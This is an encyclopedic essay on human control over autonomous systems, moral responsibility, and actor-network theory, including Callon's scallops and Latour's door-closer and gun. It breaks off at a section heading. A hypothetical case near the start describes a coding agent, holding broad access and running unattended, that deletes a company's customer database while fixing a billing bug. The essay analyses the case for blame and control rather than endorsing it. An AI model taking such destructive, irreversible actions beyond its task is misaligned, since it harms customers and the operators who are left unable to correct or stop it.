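# Human Control over Autonomous Systems and the Attribution of Agency to Them

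## What do agency, control and responsibility mean when a machine acts?

Human control over autonomous systems is the ability of people to direct, limit or stop machines that carry out tasks without instructions at each step. Attributing agency to such a system means describing it as doing things, and sometimes as deciding or trying to do them, as one would a person. Philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and engineers tend to discuss the two topics together because, when people attribute a harm to the machine, it can start to seem that its makers and users need not answer for it.

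In a hypothetical case, a subscription company discovers that its software bills some customers twice. An engineer assigns the repair to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read code, run commands and work through a job from start to finish. The job needs only the billing records, but she gives the agent a password to the company's whole database because a more limited one would take an hour to set up. Her manager approves an unattended overnight run. The agent's developer, a different firm, trained it to finish the tasks it receives. After midnight, the agent finds duplicate customer records and generates a plan to clear the tables and rebuild them. It deletes the customer database, but the rebuild fails.

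By morning, two explanations are circulating in the office. One is that the agent decided to delete the database. This leaves out the approval, the training, and the password, without which the command would have been rejected. "Decided" also suggests that something weighed the customers' loss against having tidy tables, and nothing in the story supports that.

The rival explanation, "they let it", cannot explain why this run ended in a deletion, because another run with the same engineer and the same password might have repaired the bill. Preventing a repeat requires knowing what led the program from a billing error to an empty database. The word "they" also lumps together three parties who did different things and knew different things.

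### From making a difference to deserving blame

The word "agent" causes some of the confusion, because software firms use it for a type of product. Calling a product an agent doesn't establish what kind of thing it is.

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes agency in this sense as "virtually everywhere", since things that enter into causal relations act on one another. The password and the duplicate record in the database case were both agents in this sense. Actor-network theory starts from roughly this definition and counts both people and things as actors.

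Pursuing a goal is a more demanding standard for agency. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire does not, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison. How much more demanding the standard should be is disputed. The encyclopedia describes a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal and maintains itself through a metabolism. Bacteria meet these conditions, but no artificial system does. The dispute seems to be about whether the goal must be the entity's own. Nobody assigned a bacterium the goal of keeping itself alive, whereas an engineer gave the coding agent its task. Someone who doesn't mind where a goal comes from will therefore count the coding agent as an agent.

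Agency in the thin sense means making a difference and pursuing a goal. Agency in the thick sense means acting on one's own intentions or reasons, which is what most philosophers of action since Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson have meant by the term. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar by doing so, alerting the burglar is still something they did, because they meant to turn on the light. In the same way, the engineer exposed the customer records when she intentionally handed over the password, even though she did not mean to expose them.

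The coding agent's deletion fits that pattern only if the program has intentions. If it does, it may have cleared the tables intentionally and destroyed the customer list unintentionally; otherwise, the deletion is merely something that happened. Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism permits talk of beliefs and desires wherever such talk predicts behaviour well. The agent would probably meet that standard, because someone reading the night's logs can guess its next command by supposing that it "wants" the bill fixed and "believes" that a rebuild will fix it. Realists also require internal states that actually carry those contents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Davidson thought that such attitudes require linguistic competence, a condition that he took to exclude animals but that less clearly excludes a language model.

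The last step is being open to blame, which makes something a moral agent. Having intentions isn't enough. Young children have them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that people generally think young children lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The same entry reports Gary Watson's explanation that to blame someone is to address a moral demand to them, which is pointless if they cannot understand the demand. A coding agent can produce a fluent apology for the deletion, but whether anything in it understands what the apology is about is again the realist's question.

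### Agency as a profile

These steps can give the impression that a machine either clears a bar or falls short of it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action then find it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. A working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan avoids the ladder altogether. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, which they updated in July 2026, treat an agent as a point in a space with several dimensions. They name seven capacities, each a matter of degree, and call the pattern an "agential profile". Here are three machines set against the seven:

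| Capacity | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of surroundings, own state and options | One temperature reading | A map of the room, a dust reading | Code, files, error messages, available tools |
| Goal-directedness | A temperature that the owner sets | A clean floor, as the maker defines it | A task from the engineer, plus sub-goals that it generates |
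| Expectation: putting a value on each option | None | Little or none | Compares possible fixes, unevenly |
| Decision-making | On or off, by a fixed rule | When to start and stop | A choice among very many commands |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Periodic checks of the floor | Long chains of steps, with tests along the way |
| Learning from feedback | None | Learns the layout | Adjusts to results during the job |
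| Autonomy: doing all this without intervention | Complete, within one loop | Considerable, within one room | Hours of work, wherever its access reaches |

The thermostat is similar to the motion-sensitive light switch that Chai and Railton rank lowest, a device with a fixed set of responses to outside stimuli. They think the robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. To argue this, they compare it with a speck of dust. A draught might carry the speck along the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but we explain the speck's path by the draught, and the vacuum cleaner's by its map, its dust sensor and the job of cleaning.

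In the database case, this lets us ask which of the coding agent's capacities caused the damage, rather than whether it was "really" an agent. One was planning, since nobody had specified a rebuild. Another was expectation, since the agent greatly underestimated the harm a deletion would do. Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of the goals of present AI agents, and that the agents' own freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans, which is how the deletion came about.

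The profile has no units, and two careful people could easily disagree about how much expectation to attribute to a language model. The seven capacities also do not amount to moral agency. Chai and Railton list self-reflection, an understanding of other minds and self-regulation by norms as further capacities of more sophisticated agents.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Their seventh capacity, autonomy, means different things in engineering and philosophy. In engineering, an autonomous system is one that can carry out its task without instructions at each step. "Operational autonomy" is a safer name for this, because Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" for something else. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), autonomy is the will's property of being a law to itself. A person is autonomous in this sense when they act on principles they could will as laws for everyone, and recognise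 those principles as binding for that reason rather than because of a command or an appetite. The coding agent had operational autonomy from the moment the engineer went home, but running unattended is no evidence that it had autonomy in Kant's sense.

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler draws a similar distinction between systems to which people cede control in some domain and fully self-governing agents. Following Margaret Boden, he counts a system as more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its inner mechanisms, the more those mechanisms organise themselves, and the more the system can reflect on them and change them. He argues that a system could rate highly on all three and still not be an agent that arrives at its own life-plan and revises it in light of experience. Even a career burglar can have such a plan, so having one is not quite what Kant meant by autonomy.

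Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, would rather drop the word "autonomy". He is responding to Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who use it in the engineering sense for machines and reserve the moral sense for humans. Against the engineering sense, he cites Richard Alterman's observation that developers take a system back from "running" to "getting ready" whenever it hits an error, so its apparent independence is partly their work. Against the moral sense, he objects that Johnson rests it on a contested theory of free will. The point about development is good, and it applies to the coding agent, whose tendency to finish tasks came from its training. But we still need the engineering sense to describe the hours between midnight and morning, when nobody was in a position to step in.

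Calling a machine autonomous should not imply that it is to blame for what it does. Tollon imagines a military drone that flies itself from take-off to a target that a human programmed. Civilians turn out to be there. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but nobody would hold it morally responsible for the human's error.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts give two conditions for a person to deserve blame, both of which are found in Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The action must originate in the person, without outside compulsion, and the person must be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) starts from these two conditions in discussing AI, on the assumption that only humans can be responsible agents.

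John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out as the most influential of its kind, ask for "guidance control", which a person can have even if she could not have done otherwise. The process that produced the action has to be the person's own, and it has to respond to reasons. Someone under hypnosis lacks this control because he would do the same whatever reasons there were. The engineer clearly had it over her decision about the password, since she would presumably have spent the hour if a colleague had told her that the agent might delete tables. She did not have it over the deletion itself, because no reason that occurred to her at home in bed could have altered the program's next command. If blame requires control over the deletion, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody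 meets the conditions for it.

The knowledge condition is at least as hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. It seems that we can blame John only if we suppose that he knew what he was doing, knew what made it wrong, foresaw the consequences and believed he had an alternative, though some philosophers deny the last requirement. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

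Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Some require a belief that an event of just that kind could follow. On their view the engineer is not responsible, because she never pictured an empty customer database. Others require only a general belief that someone might be harmed, or go by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. An engineer who knows why companies restrict passwords will struggle to deny responsibility by either of these standards.

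The manager's defence is that he did not know how wide the access was. Most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse that causes the ignorance a "benighting act". John's was throwing away the operating booklet unread, and the manager's would be signing the request without opening it. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that this leads to a regress. The manager is to blame for not reading the request only if he was aware, as he signed, that not reading it was wrong. If he wasn't, any blame must rest on a still earlier lapse, which has to meet the same condition. Since people seldom neglect things in full awareness that they are doing wrong, the argument would make much ordinary blame unjustified.

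Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems blameworthy, and that Zimmerman's view would let people escape blame by avoiding the thought that they might be doing wrong. This reply looks especially strong when people delegate work to machines, because a manager who approves overnight runs can easily avoid learning what happens in them.

### Who owes what to whom

Here, a person is responsible for something if others may rightly blame or praise them for it, or ask them to put it right. This requires more than having caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but whether he deserves blame is still open.

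Answerability is narrower and means owing others an explanation and justification of what was done. Philosophers have also given the word several more technical meanings. David Shoemaker, for example, uses it for responsibility that tracks a person's evaluative judgements. The manager owes the customers an account of why the company let a program run on their records overnight, even if the account is a good one and nobody blames him.

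Liability means owing compensation or facing a penalty under the law, with or without moral fault. Many legal systems make employers pay for their employees' negligence, and producers for defective products, even when the employer or producer did nothing wrong. A liable party doesn't need a conscience either. Chai and Railton point out that states fine and break up corporations, although a corporation has no unified psyche.

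For the near future, Chai and Railton assign responsibility for AI agents' actions to the producer or the user. They expect this to be difficult when neither seems to be at fault, such as when a self-driving car that has passed every safety standard has an accident even though its human "co-pilot" took due care. The database case is messier because somebody did cut a corner, but it leads to the same difficulty.

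Three claims about that night all look true:

- The machine's part must be explained, because the password and the approval do not account for the deletion.
- The machine's part was not anyone's act. No person chose the deletion, and nobody has shown that the program has intentions of its own.
- Someone must answer for the harm.

They are hard to hold together because people commonly assume that we are responsible only for our own acts, which puts the last two in conflict. One way to resolve the conflict is to hold the engineer and the manager responsible for what they did, the password and the approval. The deletion is then only a consequence of their acts, and what happened in the program between midnight and morning no longer seems to affect anyone's responsibility. Calling the deletion the program's own act makes what happened there relevant again, but it leaves the customers with a complaint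 against something that cannot repay them and, as far as anyone can tell, does not understand the complaint.

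## How does actor-network theory come to say that things act?

In actor-network theory, it is correct to say that the coding agent acted when it deleted the customer database, whether or not it wanted or intended anything. The sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed this way of talking in the 1980s while studying scientists and engineers.

Actor-network theory began as a complaint by sociologists about their own profession. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) observes that sociologists who studied scientific disputes were careful not to take sides on the science, but explained how the disputes ended by citing social classes, interests or professional norms as if those were established facts. Sociologists argue about classes and norms as much as physicists argue about neutrinos, so Callon saw no reason to treat society as settled and nature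 as in doubt. He proposed to describe the two together, as one set of relations among people and things.

The "network" in the theory's name refers to these relations, not to a giant overarching web. Latour (1999) says it means the summing up of many interactions, through devices, forms and formulae, in some very small, local place. In Callon's study, one such place was a conference room in Brest.

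### Scallops in St Brieuc Bay

By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the scallops at Brest, in Brittany, and catches in nearby St Brieuc Bay were falling too. Three researchers from a French public body for ocean research had been to Japan, where scallop farmers hung collectors in the sea for the larvae to anchor themselves to. The young scallops grew there out of reach of predators until the farmers sowed them on the seabed. The researchers hoped to do the same at St Brieuc, but the French scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species, and nobody knew for certain whether its larvae would anchor.

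Callon divides what the researchers did next into four steps, which overlap in practice. He calls the whole process translation because they gradually came to state, in their own terms, what everyone else was and wanted.

The three researchers started by telling the others what their problems were, which Callon calls problematisation. According to their reports, the fishermen cared about their long-term income but were fishing the bay empty, fellow scientists wanted to advance knowledge but knew almost nothing about this species, and the scallops would multiply if something sheltered them. All three problems led to the same question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, and the researchers were the ones to answer it. Callon calls a point that everyone has to go through an "obligatory passage point".

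Intended allies can still be lost, so the next step, interessement, is to get between them and whatever might draw them away. Callon takes the word from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between. For the larvae, the researchers used lines of fine-mesh bags, which let the water through but held off starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, they used meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock.

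Enrolment is the step at which the other actors take up the roles laid out for them. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. The researchers learned by trial and error that larvae anchored better in the inner part of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and within five metres of the sea floor. They also found that larvae developed more slowly on collectors made of straw, broom or vegetable horsehair. Callon describes this process as a negotiation, the longest the researchers had with anyone. The researchers' colleagues asked only that they acknowledge earlier work on the species, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

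Finally, in mobilisation, a few come to stand for many. About a hundred larvae in the nets were enough to convince the scientists about all the scallops in the bay, just as a few delegates committed all the fishermen. The researchers counted the larvae and plotted the counts as curves, which they could take to a meeting in Brest in November 1974. There they spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and, through the colleagues who attended, for science.

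In the following years, the collectors stayed empty. Then, one Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went into the protected area and took the scallops that had grown from the first larvae. Callon calls both events "dissidence". The later larvae did not behave as the first hundred had led everyone to expect, and the fishermen broke the promise their delegates had made.

The scallops are actors in this story because their anchoring, and later their failure to anchor, affected everybody else's plans. Skill in meetings could not put larvae into the nets, and once the nets stayed empty, the director of the researchers' laboratory and the organisations paying for the experiment began to have doubts. In his notes, Callon explains that he uses "actor" as semioticians, who study signs and stories, use "actant". An actant is anything that does something in a story, so a king, a dragon and a ring can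 all be actants.

Some of Callon's comparisons go further than his argument needs. He says that an anchored larva is equivalent to a vote, since in both cases somebody counts a few individuals and gains the right to speak for a silent majority. The counting looks alike, but a fisherman who votes for a delegate knows he is choosing one and can complain later that the delegate misled him. Callon's account cannot include this difference because he set out to describe people and larvae in the same terms.

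### Giving a door-closer a porter's work

People make machines to do particular jobs, whereas the scallops were there before the researchers arrived. In *Where are the missing masses?*, Latour (1992) discusses machines using a note he found on a door at La Villette in Paris one freezing February. It said that the "groom", the automatic door-closer, was on strike, and asked people for God's sake to keep the door closed.

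To find out what such a device does, he recommends imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone who wants to come in has to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. If there is no closer, every visitor has to remember to shut the door, or the building has to hire a porter. A porter is an improvement because only one person needs discipline instead of hundreds, but he may fall asleep or wander off. A spring will close the door at any hour, whoever comes through.

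Latour calls this handing over of work "delegation", and one can delegate to a porter as well as to a spring. The work changes in the process. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to be quick or get a bloody nose. A hydraulic closer is gentler because it stores the energy from each person's push and releases it slowly. But Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough to get in, and anyone carrying furniture had trouble too. He uses "prescription", a term from his colleague Madeleine Akrich, for the behaviour that a device requires of its users. Whoever fitted the closer presumably wanted to keep out the cold and never thought about people too weak to push the door, so the fitter's wishes alone can't explain their exclusion.

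Speed bumps work by delegation too. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) imagines campus engineers who want drivers to slow down to protect students. The engineers could use signs to appeal to drivers' conscience, but a speed bump gives drivers a different reason to slow down, which is to protect their own cars' suspension, and it works day and night while the engineers are elsewhere. Latour thinks the engineers are still involved, and writes that the bump is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers". He rejects critics' charge that this way of talking is fetishism.

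Looking like a person has little to do with being an actor in this sense. In the kitchen of the old hospital in Beaune, a hidden stone drives the spit of a sixteenth-century meat roaster after the cook has wound up the mechanism. A small mechanical man on the roaster, le Petit Bertrand, smiles, moves his head and seems to turn the spit. Latour remembers that as a child he liked to believe in the little man anyway. He distinguishes an actant, which is anything that acts, from an actor in a narrower sense, which is whatever people make the source of an action. The stone is an actant because it turns the meat, while the little man is an actor in the narrower sense because people credit him with turning it.

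By 2005, Latour had reduced the test for an actor to whether a thing makes a difference to what some other agent does. This test is very easy to pass. According to a newspaper report he mentions in his essay on the door-closer, Danish police cut speeding by a third by putting cardboard policemen beside the road. The cardboard policemen count as actors under this test, and so would a puddle that people walk around.

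Latour's distinction between intermediaries and mediators is more helpful. An intermediary passes on a force or a meaning without changing it, so anyone who knows what went in can predict what will come out. A mediator changes what passes through it, and the same object can go from being an intermediary to being a mediator. As Latour points out, nobody thinks about the overhead projector during a lecture while it is putting slides on the wall. When it breaks, the repairers open it and find a collection of parts, each of which can fail in its own way.

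If the coding agent in the database case had only carried out the billing repair, we could treat it as an intermediary and explain everything that happened that night by what the engineer asked for. But the plan to clear and rebuild the tables originated in the agent, which makes the agent a mediator whether or not it decided anything.

### The gun and the gunman

A person can leave a door-closer to do its work, but a gun stays in the hand. Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, uses the gun to examine what happens to the person holding it. He revised the paper for his 1999 chapter, where the discussion begins with two slogans. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, while the National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, says that people kill people. The campaigners' view is that having a gun may turn a law-abiding citizen into a killer, whereas the Association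 holds that the person is already good or bad and the gun only makes the killing quicker.

Latour describes three possible outcomes when an angry man who cannot get his revenge unaided picks up a gun. He may do just what he had planned, in which case the gun was merely a tool, as the National Rifle Association says. Or the gun's "script", meaning what guns are for, may replace his plan. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears that matches neither the plan nor the script. The man had only wanted to hurt someone, but now that he is holding a gun, he wants to kill. The actor is then the man and the gun together, which Latour calls a citizen-gun or gun-citizen. The gun has changed too, because a gun aimed at someone screaming is a different object from a gun in a drawer.

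Latour gives no evidence that a new goal is the more common outcome. How often holding a weapon changes what people want is a question for psychologists, and the argument would be much weaker if such changes turned out to be rare. His more general point about composition does not depend on the answer. When a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, Latour says, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. Likewise, he writes, "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies". He accepts calling one participant the prime mover, provided that the explanation still includes the others.

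The number of participants depends on the description. To show that an actant can be an individual, a group or a part of either, Latour notes that one could replace the gunman with a class of unemployed people, or with his unconscious motives, and the gun with the action of a trigger on a cartridge, or with what the gun lobby puts into children's hands. The choice matters to gun manufacturers, who are left out of the description of the trigger and cartridge but brought in by the one that mentions the gun lobby. Someone who wants to know who is behind a shooting would therefore need a reason to prefer one description, which Latour does not give.

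### What the rule of symmetry requires

The scallop and gun examples both rest on a rule that Callon calls generalised symmetry. The sociologist David Bloor had asked his colleagues to explain the opposing views in a scientific dispute in the same terms, whichever side won. Callon extends this to everything the dispute is about. The observer has to describe nature and society, and the technical and social sides of a problem, in a single vocabulary. The observer can choose the vocabulary. Callon thinks that infinitely many are possible, and he claims no special validity for his own.

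This is a rule of description, and a fairly harmless one. An accountant can enter wages and electricity in the same column without implying that workers and electricity are the same kind of thing. An observer who follows the rule won't decide in advance that the people explain everything. At St Brieuc, both the larvae and the fishermen wrecked the plan, so a sociologist who looked only at the fishermen would have missed half the explanation.

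In his conclusion, however, Callon also makes a claim about causes. He says the researchers needed the scallops as much as the fishermen to establish that larvae anchor, and that all the categories of actors are "equally important". This doesn't follow from the rule, because we can use one vocabulary for two things without knowing how much each contributed. It also doesn't follow from the project's need for both. A fire needs oxygen and a match, but an investigator who wants to know why a particular house burned down will ask about the match.

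Latour's test of imagining the device away supports only a more modest causal claim, that things make a difference we would overlook if we left them out. Brey (2005) describes a stronger position, which he calls realist: an artefact's agency is a feature of the artefact itself and can't be reduced to the agency of the people who make, regulate or use it. He says that many studies of how design constrains people seem to support this position, including Latour's examples of seat belts and hotel keys. These seem to me mixed evidence at best if "irreducible" means that nobody's intentions explain the effect. The grandmother at the door is a better case than the seat-belt alarm, which does exactly what its engineers wanted when it keeps sounding until the driver buckles up.

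On the most ambitious reading, symmetry is a claim about what exists. Latour (1994), in *A Mythical Account of How Humans and Non-humans Swap Properties*, denies that a human or a technique can exist as such. He argues that we find exchanges of properties and abilities between the two. In the 1999 chapter, he says an inquiry should begin by following these exchanges and not by assuming subjects and objects, though it may arrive at them later. His example is a gunner without a gun, who is no longer a soldier. He concedes that the man is still human, but only because the gun is one of the many artefacts that make him so.

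The example of the soldier is convincing, since some roles require equipment. The conclusion that nobody is human without artefacts requires a further argument about how people came to be what they are. Latour offers one in a long story about how people and techniques developed together, though he calls it a myth.

A reader can accept the theory's rule of description and reject its other claims. Edwin Sayes (2014), in *Actor-Network Theory and methodology*, went through the writings of the theory's leading figures to find out what they commit themselves to when they say that nonhumans have agency. He found several claims: that human societies could not hold together without things, that things are mediators, that they are members of moral and political associations, and that they gather up actions from different times and places, as the speed bump does with the engineers' work. But he argues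 that the theory's method needs only a minimal idea of agency, in which something has agency if it makes a difference, even if it has no intentions, subjectivity or free will.

This makes the slogan much easier to believe but less informative. The researchers could not have chosen between straw and nylon just by knowing that the larvae had agency in Sayes's minimal sense. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the principle of symmetry itself in 1992, and they would have objected to it even as a rule of description.

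### Do things intend anything?

Callon and Latour do not ascribe intentions to things, though their wording can suggest that they do. When Callon writes that the scallops must be "willing" to anchor, he warns in a note that this is not anthropomorphism. The reasons for the scallops' behavior may lie in their genes or in a divine plan, and it makes no difference to him. He says the same in another note about the currents, which thwarted the experiments without having any motives. He adds that the researchers sometimes talked as if starfish and currents had intentions, and that he chose his own terms to report their struggle without taking a view on the nature of what they were struggling with. However, "negotiation" and "betrayal" may not be neutral terms for shellfish, and a reader who skipped the notes could easily think he was ascribing intentions to them.

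Latour says outright that he does not want to extend subjectivity to things or regard machines as social actors. He does write of the gun's "will", but he does so when he sets out the materialist story in which the gun takes over. When he speaks for himself about the goals of things, he adds that engineers would call these goals functions, so the agency he attributes to things is the thin kind.

Intentionality and purposeful action may not be properties of objects, he says, "but they are not properties of humans either". He says they belong to institutions and to larger arrangements of people and equipment. He therefore treats people and things alike by taking intentions away from individual people, not by giving them to guns.

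This view has some merit, because many of our intentions depend on institutions. Nobody can intend to catch the evening flight to São Paulo unless there are airlines. But it seems to be the passenger, not the airline, who intends to be in Brazil by morning. If the gunman's intention belongs to the whole arrangement, it is hard to see what makes the shooting his act rather than just an event involving his finger.

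### Who is responsible for the shooting?

After introducing the two slogans, Latour asks who or what is responsible for the killing. Two pages later he answers that neither people nor guns kill, and that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." He then moves on to the chimpanzee.

The sentence could mean that each actant contributed to the death, or that each deserves some of the blame. The surrounding text is about contributions. Latour discusses how goals change and how actions combine, but doesn't mention guilt, punishment or compensation. If he meant blame, he would have to explain how a gun could bear any, since it can neither justify itself nor pay damages. He also doesn't say how large the shares are, or whether the gunman's shrinks each time the description adds a manufacturer or a lobby. His remark about prime movers would allow him to hold the gunman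 chiefly responsible, but he doesn't draw that conclusion.

At the end of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour writes that in the realm of techniques no one is in command, neither people nor technology. If blame requires control, as is usually thought, this would seem to clear the gunman, and everybody else, of blame. Latour doesn't draw that conclusion, and he may well think that people can be to blame for what they do not fully command, but he does not discuss it.

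Latour comes nearest to this in a note to the essay on the door-closer, where he uses "ascription" for the step of attributing an effect to one part of a set-up, such as someone's genius, the workers' efforts or the technology. He regards this as a further decision, as important as the others but derived from them. A court that convicts the gunman makes an ascription in this sense. An actor-network theorist could describe in detail how the court reached it, including what the ballistics report contributed and which people never came up in the trial, but would need another theory to say whether the court convicted the right person.

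## Can people and things be explained in the same terms?

Callon's rule of generalised symmetry requires one vocabulary for people and things. Its best-known criticism is *Epistemological chicken*, in which Collins and Yearley (1992) criticised Callon's paper on the scallops and Latour's on the door-closer. The title refers to a game in which children run across a road in front of oncoming cars, and whoever runs last wins. Collins and Yearley thought that their fellow sociologists of science had started competing in a similar way, each daring the others to be a little more sceptical.

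Their main argument is a dilemma. If a sociologist writes that the larvae anchored to the collectors, he may mean only that the researchers said so. In that case, he is reporting scientific knowledge, which people produced, and he should explain it by what those people did, without reference to the larvae.

Or he may mean that the larvae really anchored. But the researchers have the nets and the training to find that out. He can repeat what they told him, which adds nothing about larvae and gives up his independence from the people he is studying, or he can say something different, which means doing marine biology without the expertise. Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, draws the conclusion that sociologists should stick to explaining what people say about things, though he doesn't accept it himself.

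Callon's paper is open to this objection. His information about the larvae, such as their slower development on straw, comes from the three researchers whose rise and fall he wants to explain.

Still, borrowing a fact from experts is often harmless. A historian who writes that rain delayed an army relies on weather records for the rain, but adds its effect on the army. The dilemma is most serious when the borrowed fact is what people in the story are arguing about, as anchoring was at St Brieuc. Someone investigating the deleted customer database is in a better position. She has to rely on engineers to read the logs, but she is trying to find out which of their explanations is right, not to stay neutral between them.

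### Scallops as characters in a text

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, their reply in the same volume, Callon and Latour (1992) said their critics had accused them of bringing back naturalism, which explains scientists' beliefs by appeal to nature, and technical determinism, which holds that machines determine how people live. They replied that Collins and Yearley had trapped themselves and that actor-network theory was the only way out.

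As Pickering reconstructs it, the solution is semiotics, the study of signs and stories from which Callon took the word "actant". In a text, agents appear, fade away and change places, and something that starts as a guess can become a real entity and then a guess again. The anchoring larvae of St Brieuc, for example, went from a possibility to nearly a fact and then back into doubt. A sociologist can trace these changes without vouching for any claim about larvae. Pickering adds that he isn't confident he has understood Callon and Latour, and suspects that many of their critics and admirers haven't either.

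If Pickering has understood the reply correctly, it refutes the charge that sociologists lack the expertise to speak for scallops. It is much weaker against the other half of the dilemma, because the characters in these texts have human authors. Pickering regards the appeal to semiotics as a retreat. He was attracted to actor-network theory by the idea that instruments and substances do things in the world, and not only in descriptions of it. He also points out that only people read scientific texts, even if instruments help to write them.

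The researchers at St Brieuc had already described the scallop larvae in their reports as larvae that anchor, but the collector nets stayed empty. If the scallops are only characters in a story, Callon has to give up the most interesting part of his case, that something other than a person upset the plan.

### Two kinds of symmetry

Collins did not object to symmetry as such. In *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (2014), a later reply to the philosopher Christopher Norris, he uses the Catholic mass to explain what he means by it. Many people in the north of Ireland believe that the bread and wine represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the south believe that they become the body and blood. A symmetrical account explains both beliefs by upbringing. It leaves open whether the bread changes, and a belief that comes from upbringing may still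 be true.

An asymmetrical account would explain one side's belief by upbringing and the other's by the facts. Collins argues that this works only if the people who are right can perceive the truth more or less directly. If they need someone to interpret what they see, their upbringing is again part of the explanation. He thinks almost nothing in science can be perceived directly. He had followed the search for gravitational waves for more than forty years, and both sides in its disputes argued with the same techniques and methods. He therefore advises analysts to proceed as though the natural world had no effect on what people believe about it. He calls this advice about method methodological relativism.

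Collins treats rival beliefs alike by leaving the bread and wine out of the explanation. Callon includes the scallops in his, because he wants to treat people and things alike. He also wanted to be impartial between the parties to a dispute, a separate principle that he called agnosticism. The two principles can conflict, because an observer who says that the larvae failed to anchor has sided with whoever predicted that failure.

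David Bloor, whose idea of symmetry Callon had extended, defended the older version in *Anti-Latour* (1999). He objected that sociologists like him were trying to explain people's beliefs about nature, not to explain nature by society, and that they accepted that nature helps to cause those beliefs. One of his examples was the dispute between the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft over whether the electron carries the smallest possible charge. If Millikan was right, electrons helped to cause both his belief in them and Ehrenhaft's disbelief, so they can't explain why the two men disagreed.

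In *For Bloor and Beyond*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Latour acknowledged his debt to Bloor. But he said he could not keep Bloor's approach intact because its definition of the social world was impossible. This objection resembles Callon's original complaint about colleagues who treated society as settled and nature as in doubt. On its own, it does not refute the point about the electrons.

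A better answer to Bloor starts from his own reasoning. He is right that a difference must be explained by something that differs, so when two people disagree about the same thing, we should look for the explanation in the people. But at St Brieuc the same researchers put out collectors in successive years, and the larvae anchored only at first. An explanation that mentions only the researchers would leave out what varied. "They let it" had the same problem in the database case.

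### Asking the fishermen why

Someone who includes things in an explanation still has to decide how to describe them. Callon used "dissidence" for both the empty nets and the fishermen's raid. The word fits both because it leaves out what a person would need to know to prevent either one. Anyone could have asked the fishermen why they did it. They might have said that they needed the money, in which case compensation might have prevented the raid, or that they had never agreed to the promise their delegates made for them, in which case a vote among all the fishermen might have. Nobody can ask larvae for their reasons, and empty nets need a different kind of remedy, such as a more sheltered spot.

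Elizabeth Anscombe built her account of action in *Intention* (1957) around the question "Why?" On her view, what someone does is intentional if we can properly ask that question and expect a reason in reply, rather than a cause. If pepper makes a man sneeze, it is the cause of his sneeze, not his reason for sneezing.

A defender of Callon could say that he only asked observers not to decide in advance who has reasons, so they may record the fishermen's reasons when they find them. That is sensible, but the finished explanation of the raid will then include reasons, unlike the explanation of the empty nets, so the two will no longer be in the same terms.

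Pickering thinks that many people give up on actor-network theory over intention, and that they are right that people have intentions and things don't. He mentions two ways of avoiding this difference. Malcolm Ashmore attributed intentions to a cat flap, which Pickering finds brave and amusing but not very persuasive. John Law instead described human agents as effects of networks, which Pickering reads as denying that people have intentions. Pickering suspects that Latour can't do without human intentions. Latour's account of how scientists win allies by translating other people's interests makes sense to Pickering only if the people on both sides have intentions.

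Dropping intentions also makes the people in the story less believable. Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, complains that Latour removes the social context from his explanations and, with it, his main characters' inner lives. They become heroes who all see at once which facts are hard, which costs are too large and which rivals have too many allies. But people often disagree about these things. The engineer thought an hour was too long to spend setting up a limited password, while a more cautious colleague would have spent it. An account that simply records the hour as "too long" doesn't explain why the two would judge it differently.

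### Glaser and the bubble chamber

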